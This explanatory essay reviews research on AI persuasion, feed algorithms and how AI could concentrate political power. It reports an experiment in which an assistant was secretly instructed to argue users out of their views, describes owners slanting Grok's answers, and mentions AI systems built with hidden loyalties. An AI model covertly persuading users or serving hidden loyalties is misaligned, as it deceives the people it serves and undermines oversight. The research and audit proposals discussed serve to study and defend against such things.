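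Chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare for conversations on issues the debaters had chosen. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had trained against it. The advantage seems to come from the number of claims AI can make, and participants could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

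### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within months. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' experiment remained after one month. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that used chatbots in the spring would therefore have to repeat the conversations before an autumn election.

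Chatbots can also change what people do. In the same project, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, though neither affected a new decision about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour such as signing petitions. But the conversations that change opinions most do not always lead to action, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide to how many people would vote differently.

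### When users choose the subject

All these experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it does not. They built their own assistant, with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks. The researchers then divided these people at random into three groups for eight more weeks:

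- For the first group, the assistant argued against each user's own view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The second group used the ordinary assistant.
- The third group also used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot proposal. Covert persuasion changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

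One reason for the difference is that the assistant seldom had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The brief mentions also had little effect on the users who did see them. Among users who received at least one argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

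If these figures applied to an election, covertly persuading every voter would move the result by about 1 point, roughly as much as openly persuading only 5 per cent of voters (5% × 21 is about 1). An owner whose assistant served half of all voters might therefore gain half a point covertly, which is slightly more than the best estimates of Fox News's effect in 2000 and could decide a close race.

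The real effect could be smaller or larger. Few Americans have firm opinions about basic income, so the same method would probably change fewer votes for president. But the researchers told the assistant to be subtle and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, keep trying to influence users for years, and slant the sources the model searches.

Users also seldom bring up elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in late September 2026. Users discussed elections or voting in about one conversation in 200 and asked for a voting recommendation in one in 10,000. These requests may still matter, because people who ask how to vote may not have decided.

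### What X's feed did to its users

A social media feed can show political posts to people who came for sport and never asked about politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on the social network X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others. The researchers paid American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

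Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions to the right:

| View or behaviour | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

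The switch did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. It seems to have affected opinions mainly among Republicans and independents.

The algorithmic feed showed more political posts than the chronological feed, especially conservative ones. Posts from news outlets made up 11 per cent of the algorithmic feed, compared with about 27 per cent of the chronological feed, while posts from political activists made up 27 per cent, compared with 21 per cent. For the five-link chain, the loss of news may matter as much as the conservative slant, because a report on a tax exemption is more likely to come from a newspaper than from an activist.

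People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, however, kept the same opinions. This could explain why an earlier study detected no change in users' political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms.

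Changes in whom people follow may explain both results. If an algorithm shows someone posts by ten activists and the person starts to follow them, the activists' posts stay in the feed after the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this on X, where people newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. The Meta experiment only turned the algorithm off, so it could not have detected an effect that had already happened.

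Other explanations are possible. Facebook and X have different users and owners, and the quarter of participants who had chosen X's chronological feed may have been unusually responsive in ways the researchers could not measure. If the explanation above is right, however, letting users switch off a feed's ranking is a weak remedy. European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling, but switching to it would not undo what people had already learned or remove the accounts they had started to follow.

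The X experiment measured opinions on a real platform, which makes it better evidence about everyday influence than experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot, but it did not measure votes. Another experiment, which paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election, did record self-reported votes. Leaving Facebook reduced net votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Together, the experiments show that chatbots and feeds can change political opinions, but not that either has decided an election.

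### Whether owners choose the slant

Owners have changed their models' political answers at least a few times. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. That July Musk apologised for a Grok answer that gave misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it. According to *The New York Times*, the next version's answer was low birth rates.

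The second case is better evidence of an owner's control, because Musk announced the change himself. In both cases, the intervention was crude and users noticed it quickly. A company that made its assistant slightly less likely to mention a wealth tax would be much harder to catch, so the lack of other well-documented cases is only weak evidence that such interventions are rare.

A slant in a feed does not prove that the owner wanted it. X's algorithmic feed favoured conservative posts in 2023, when Musk owned the company. But Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found the feed already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, under different owners. Ranking posts by how much reaction they get could produce this slant without any political aim. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

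Governments can also influence assistants' answers. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Fortune (2025) reports that a White House adviser publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. A large government contract could work like the benefits in Besley and Prat's capture condition, since it rewards a company for answers that officials like.

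### What outsiders can check

In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, asked 160 American ChatGPT users to enter the same election questions in their own accounts, both with and without ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's slant, with the memory setting hidden from them.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved about 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, it openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. These preliminary results suggest that the slant came from what the answers emphasised, and that it followed the user's politics rather than the company's. Such an assistant would change few votes, but it might make people less likely to hear reasons to leave a party that has governed badly.

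By contrast, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. Both accounts could be accurate, because answers vary with the assistant and the wording of the question.

That variation makes small slants hard to find. An auditor comparing two independent sets of answers would need about 1,600 answers in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Asking the same person's assistant the same question under both settings would require fewer answers. The auditor also has to repeat the test whenever the company updates the model.

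Auditors must also decide what counts as balance. Anthropic tests its own and rival models with pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its grading. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two companies' graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked. A model that wrote a strong essay for low taxes on capital and politely avoided writing one for high taxes could pass a test graded this way.

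Companies disclose some of this voluntarily. xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how it measures and tries to prevent political bias. But a published prompt does not show what a model learned in training. X released its source code a few months before the feed experiment, yet the researchers still had to record what users saw to learn which posts it promoted.

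Proposed laws mostly address deceptive content. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* supports an American bill against knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates. The bill is aimed at faked videos and would not obviously apply to an assistant that gave accurate but one-sided answers about taxes.

Regular independent audits would be more useful, because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what an assistant writes. Velez and colleagues point out that an owner who pushes harder to change more minds also becomes easier to detect.

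### Rivals, open models and newcomers

An owner who slants an assistant may also lose customers. In the eight-week experiment, users of the covertly persuasive assistant rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and these users did not use the assistant less during the study, when the researchers were paying them. Switching to a rival protects users only if its answers are different, and rивals might give similar answers about taxes on AI profits.

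Open-weight models provide a further check. After DeepSeek released a model that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer them and published the result. Only the developer of a closed model could retrain it this way. Retraining can also give more groups the power to persuade. In the 2025 British experiments, choosing among the replies of a small open-weight model that could run on a laptop raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. A poorly funded party or a foreign government could use that method.

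Cheap persuasion should help newcomers most where they currently can't afford staff. The professional fundraisers who competed with AI earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. An AI model can write its side of such a conversation for pence. A new party could also use AI to translate leaflets, answer voters' questions and search public records.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) consider two ways established powers might still gain. Rich organisations can pay for the best models and for access to more people. Even if every campaign could use the same models, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the models argue for. The first advantage would shrink if good open-weight models remained available, but a newcomer with a persuasive chatbot would still have to compete for people's attention to get them to talk to it, and advertising is one of the main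 ways to do that.

Voters can also use assistants for themselves. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by freesystems, finds that Americans mostly ask for information rather than recommendations, and ask more as elections approach. Assistants could help most in primaries, where party labels do not tell voters how the candidates differ. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes instructions people can give an ordinary assistant to compare candidates in the language and level of detail they prefer. The toolkit's developers warn that the assistant may invent facts or have biases of its own. Reliable answers would reduce the share of uninformed voters on which the donor models depend, though perhaps mainly among people who already follow politics.

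Assistants can correct false beliefs as well as create them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that answered their evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Across nine trials of this kind, Velez and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect they found in their own experiment with an open conversation about basic income. A later experiment found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than any special trust in AI.

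Other researchers have used the same kind of conversation to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on the instructions the assistant receives. Warnings may give people some protection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a short warning helped participants resist a chatbot that then tried to change their minds. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated did not have this effect. A warning about covert persuasion would have to come from someone other than the company doing it, and a conversation can correct a false belief only if the person holding that belief is willing to discuss it.

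## How weak elections could make concentrated power permanent

Hungarian voters could still remove Viktor Orbán after years of captured media. Other rulers have fallen because they died, their soldiers changed sides or a foreign army defeated them. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could prevent rulers from losing power in any of these ways. They count concentrated power among the catastrophic risks from AI because later generations would have no way to correct it.

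*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, ranks such concentration among the world's most pressing problems and gives three reasons why the resulting regime could last. People whose work has no economic value cannot strike. A government run by AI systems could keep following a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. A power with no rivals left would not have to fear invasion or unfavourable comparison. The world is a long way from this point, since no country earns more than about a quarter of global income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

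A small group might also seize power by force, for example by secretly building military AI systems that obey it instead of the government. Elections offer little protection against that. The arguments that extend the five-link chain don't depend on a coup; every step could be legal, and voting could continue throughout.

### Why rulers have needed their people

Acemoglu and the political economist James Robinson offer the best-known explanation of why the powerful ever agreed to share power. They describe democracy as a bargain, and argue that nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution and people would not have believed a promise of better treatment.

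Suppose workers can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, and that a revolt would gain them 10 a year from then on. In that year, the elite offers them 20. Once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying, so workers can expect an average of only 2 a year and would do better to revolt. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can tax it for, say, 12 every year, even when they can't organise a revolt. That is more than they would gain from revolution.

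The elite also has to prefer this to repression. If repression would cost it 30 a year in soldiers, strikes and lost production, paying 12 in taxes is cheaper. If surveillance and automated factories cut that cost to 5, an elite deciding today would refuse to extend the vote.

Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, adds that employers came to want educated workers, and that industrial growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, which made the rich less afraid of majority rule. AI could reverse both changes. But knowing why elites granted the vote does not tell us what would happen if those reasons disappeared. After several generations, voters, judges and officials have their own reasons to defend elections, and taking away a right is harder than withholding it.

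Governments still depend heavily on working people. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of British revenue. If half of that money disappeared, the United States would lose about a third of its revenue and Britain nearly a quarter. A government that depends on these taxes has a strong financial interest in keeping people healthy, educated and employed, whoever wins the election.

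### Who would hold power, and what would happen to elections

Researchers who expect this dependence to end disagree about who would benefit. Carvalho thinks it would be a small economic and political elite. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, as well as stewards, clerks and blacksmiths, but an owner with advanced robots might need none of them. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, then use them to grow its food and clean its house. The family would pay no wages and sell nothing, so the government would have no transactions to tax, and the family would gain nothing by supporting public schools or a basic income.

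Carvalho argues that this could happen even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it. So open-weight models, which protect customers from high prices, would not stop citizens from losing their bargaining power. The self-sufficient household is the least convincing part of the argument. Such a household would still need chips, minerals and somebody to defend its property, and its suppliers could demand something in return.

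Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do not assume that any group of people would end up in charge. They distinguish two ways people keep an economy or a state working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of being needed. A government that ruins its workers' health loses tax revenue, and police ordered to shoot at crowds may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think the second has mattered more than most people realise, because no society has ever had to do without it.

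People could lose influence without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to a faster rival that does not, and a government may automate its army because its neighbour has done so. Eventually owners and politicians might also lose control, because they would be approving decisions they no longer understood. People might remain rich while losing influence or, in the worst case, be outbid by AI-run businesses for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible outcome. These outcomes are much more extreme than that of the five-link chain, in which the owners of capital still get what they want.

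In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect a few people to remain in control, at least for a time, and focus on those people's incentives. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A state funded by oil can neglect its schools without losing revenue. Drago and Laine think states funded by taxes on AI companies would face the same temptation, and they suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

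Drago and Laine also believe that the kind of technology affects how widely power is shared. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of warriors could afford bronze weapons, and that class ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread. They want developers to favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them.

In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described what elections might become. Hadshar did not expect Americans to lose the vote. In this scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems supplied by technology companies, so every candidate approves of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the largest payments to voters wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer,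 while a few people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears.

Choice in this scenario has narrowed severely by one of the earlier tests, because most of the important issues have dropped out of the campaign. Voters still have some power because the parties compete over payments, but their influence would be limited to that subject, the only one on which the owners could afford to be generous.

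### The loop between wealth and influence

All these accounts rely on a feedback loop. Wealth buys influence over policy, the policy produces more wealth, and some of that wealth buys more influence. If one extra unit of wealth buys *a* units of influence, and one unit of influence returns *b* units of wealth, then each trip round the loop multiplies the gain by *ab*. An initial gain of 1 grows to

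1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ab), if ab is less than 1.

Suppose AI makes a group of owners $100 billion richer and *ab* is 0.75. The influence they buy brings them another $75 billion, the influence they buy with that brings about $56 billion more, and their total gain levels off at $400 billion. If *ab* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink and the total grows without limit.

| Value of ab | Where a gain of 1 ends up |
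|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Small changes in *a* and *b* have large effects near the threshold. If *ab* is 0.75 and AI raises both *a* and *b* by a fifth, the product rises to 1.08 and the loop never settles. If instead campaign finance rules lower *a* by a fifth and competition law lowers *b* by a fifth, the product falls to 0.48 and the final gain is less than half what it would be at 0.75.

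Nobody has measured *ab* for AI. In earlier research, Larcinese and Parmigiani found that a tax cut for the rich increased their donations, which suggests that *a* is above zero. But Bonica and Rosenthal found little evidence that donations drive the growth of the largest fortunes, which suggests that *b* has been small, at least for donations. Neither number would stay constant in reality. Influence becomes harder to buy once the easy favours have been granted, and the owners' share cannot exceed 100%, so even an unstable loop would eventually stop.

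There are also reasons to expect the loop to strengthen. Von Knebel, like Petrova, expects the rich to spend more on resisting redistribution as inequality grows. Hadshar argues that money has always been a clumsy way of getting things done, because whoever spends it has to find, train and persuade people, and large organisations become inefficient. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. If an owner can pay for more copies of an AI worker instead, they can turn money into action faster and without anyone's consent.

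The speed of the loop matters as much as the size of *ab*. If *ab* is 1.1 and each trip round the loop takes a four-year term, an initial gain of 1 grows to about 6 after sixteen years, and voters have four elections in which to interrupt it. If each trip took six months, the gain would reach the same size in two years, possibly before a single election.

### What oil states suggest

States that depend on oil revenue are the closest precedent, because their governments can fund themselves without many productive citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

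Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, which reduces the demand for representation.
- They can afford stronger security forces.
- Growth based on oil does not bring about the social changes, such as wider education and more specialised work, that usually help people to organise.

Each has a counterpart in an AI economy, where a government might pay everyone a basic income, use AI to monitor them and have no need to train them for jobs.

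But such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so oil cannot explain how the monarchy began. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem by comparing each country with its own past, in some cases as far back as 1800, and with similar countries that lacked resources. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic, and in some of their calculations made them more so. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights.

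The evidence from individual countries is mixed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major producers. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that a government with oil money can help the poor without heavily taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. The rich would not have that reassurance with AI if the profits that paid for welfare were their own.

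Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied to Haber and Menaldo that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and started to receive most of the income. If they are right, who collects the income matters more than where it comes from. A state that owned the leading AI companies would resemble a modern oil state more closely than one that had to tax private owners. Private ownership has a different danger, which is that the companies could gain power over the state.

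In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) narrows his claim, concluding that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. This conclusion fits the critics' results better than the claim that oil destroys democracies. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democratic institutions did not. Norway, the usual example, was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

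On this evidence alone, AI income would be more likely to help China's government stay in power than to end elections in the United States. But oil states have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and fear of revolt can make even a dictator generous. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar oil and gas income per person, and one autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference largely to the threat of rebellion, which Oman's sultan faced when he came to power. Drago and Laine fear that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that threat. If they are right, the worst oil states would be a better guide to the effects of AI income than the average one.

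### Whether people would let it happen

Voters still have influence through their votes, jobs and tax payments. They could use it to pass laws that would be hard to repeal, without waiting until their labour is worthless. But it is hard to know when to act. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simulation, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before it is complete. In such an economy, workers would look strongest just before they lost their bargaining power. Voters who respond poorly to slow changes would have even less reason to respond while automation was still raising their pay.

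Wealth also does not automatically bring legal or military power. Vladimir Gusinsky's fortune did not stop a state-controlled company from taking over NTV in Russia. A government can tax an AI company, break it up or take it over, and the company has no army to resist with. This is a good reason to doubt that owners could take control of a country through wealth alone. But a government strong enough to take over the AI companies might itself become the concentrated power that people feared. Hadshar similarly argues that government regulation of AI companies makes it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

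If one group came to control nearly everything, most other powerful people would also lose, including billionaires, generals and the leaders of companies and governments, so they have reason to stop it. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalries among the powerful, and the AI donors of 2026 spent tens of millions of dollars against each other. But as with donors and media owners, rivalry protects the public only where the rivals disagree. Hadshar also raises the possibility of rival powers using AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources among themselves. Nobody knows whether such an agreement is technically possible.

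The public may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that technological upheaval has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the people who now try to corrupt AI companies' training data. Those who lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path, since the European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and China's government controls its companies much more tightly.

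Some of this resistance has already worked. American screenwriters won limits on AI use after a nearly five-month strike in 2023, and Dorrell reports that dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Voters' rejection of data centres in 2026 suggests that hostility to AI can also affect elections. But the strikes succeeded because studios and ports could not operate without the strikers, so they show only what people can achieve while they still have bargaining power. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. Such a conflict could give a government an excuse to restrict protest.

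These objections make it unlikely that power would gradually concentrate in a few hands without resistance in the next few years. They apply less to a world in which machines do nearly all the work, including soldiering and policing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether laws change before people's labour loses its value.

### Taxing and sharing capital early

One proposal is to stop taxing workers more heavily than the machines that compete with them. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25 per cent to the cost of labour but only 5 per cent to the cost of software and equipment. If a worker costs $50,000 before tax and software that does the same work costs $55,000, the worker is cheaper. After tax, the worker costs $62,500 and the software $57,750, so the employer buys the software even though it costs more before tax. Equal tax rates would remove this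 incentive, but would not save a job that software could do for $20,000.

Taxes on capital could also replace the revenue lost when wages fall. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a special tax on AI companies, against his own financial interest. But Dorrell describes International Monetary Fund research that estimated a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain would reduce households' total income by more than twice the revenue it raised, although many households would still be better off.

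Kulveit and colleagues see a political danger in relying on redistribution. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. If it instead taxes a few AI companies and supports everybody else, citizens depend on it for their income, which it could threaten to withhold. The government would also depend on the companies for money, so it would have reason to listen to them.

Giving people capital of their own might reduce this dependence. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value. A national fund would distribute the shares to all adult citizens. If nobody sold their shares, citizens would own about 22 per cent of these companies after ten years.

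Suppose wages have disappeared, the richest 1 per cent receive 35 per cent of capital income and the poorer half receive 1 per cent. If 22 per cent of all capital were then divided equally among everyone, the poorer half's share of income would rise to nearly 12 per cent, while the share of the richest 1 per cent would fall only to about 27.5 per cent. Shared ownership on this scale would do much more to give people an income than to limit what the richest could spend on politics. It would also have to include privately held companies.

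The form of ownership also affects how easily a government can take wealth back from the public. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the dividend depended on the ordinary budget. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature has continued to pay less than the old formula would. Such a payment would be even more vulnerable where voters had little influence. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take back if the courts still protected small owners. But people who needed money might sell their shares to the rich, and a ban on selling would make the shares less useful in an emergency.

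Other proposals try to limit control directly. Carvalho wants competition authorities to measure how much of the economy one person controls, as well as each company's share of its market. Someone who owns 51 per cent of a $100 billion company can have it buy 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and have each of those buy 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. That person would then control companies worth $300 billion with an economic stake of about $90 billion. Carvalho would also choose some legislators by lottery, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Donors could not influence who was selected, but lobbyists could still approach legislators chosen this way, and voters could not remove those who did badly.

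80,000 Hours recommends giving legislatures and auditors access to AI as capable as the systems that companies and governments use, and auditing those systems for hidden loyalties. This could help the people responsible for noticing a gradual shift of power, but it would not give them authority to stop it. It would also be of little use if the auditors' AI came from the company they were auditing, because a hidden bias in the auditors' system could then conceal the same bias in the company's.
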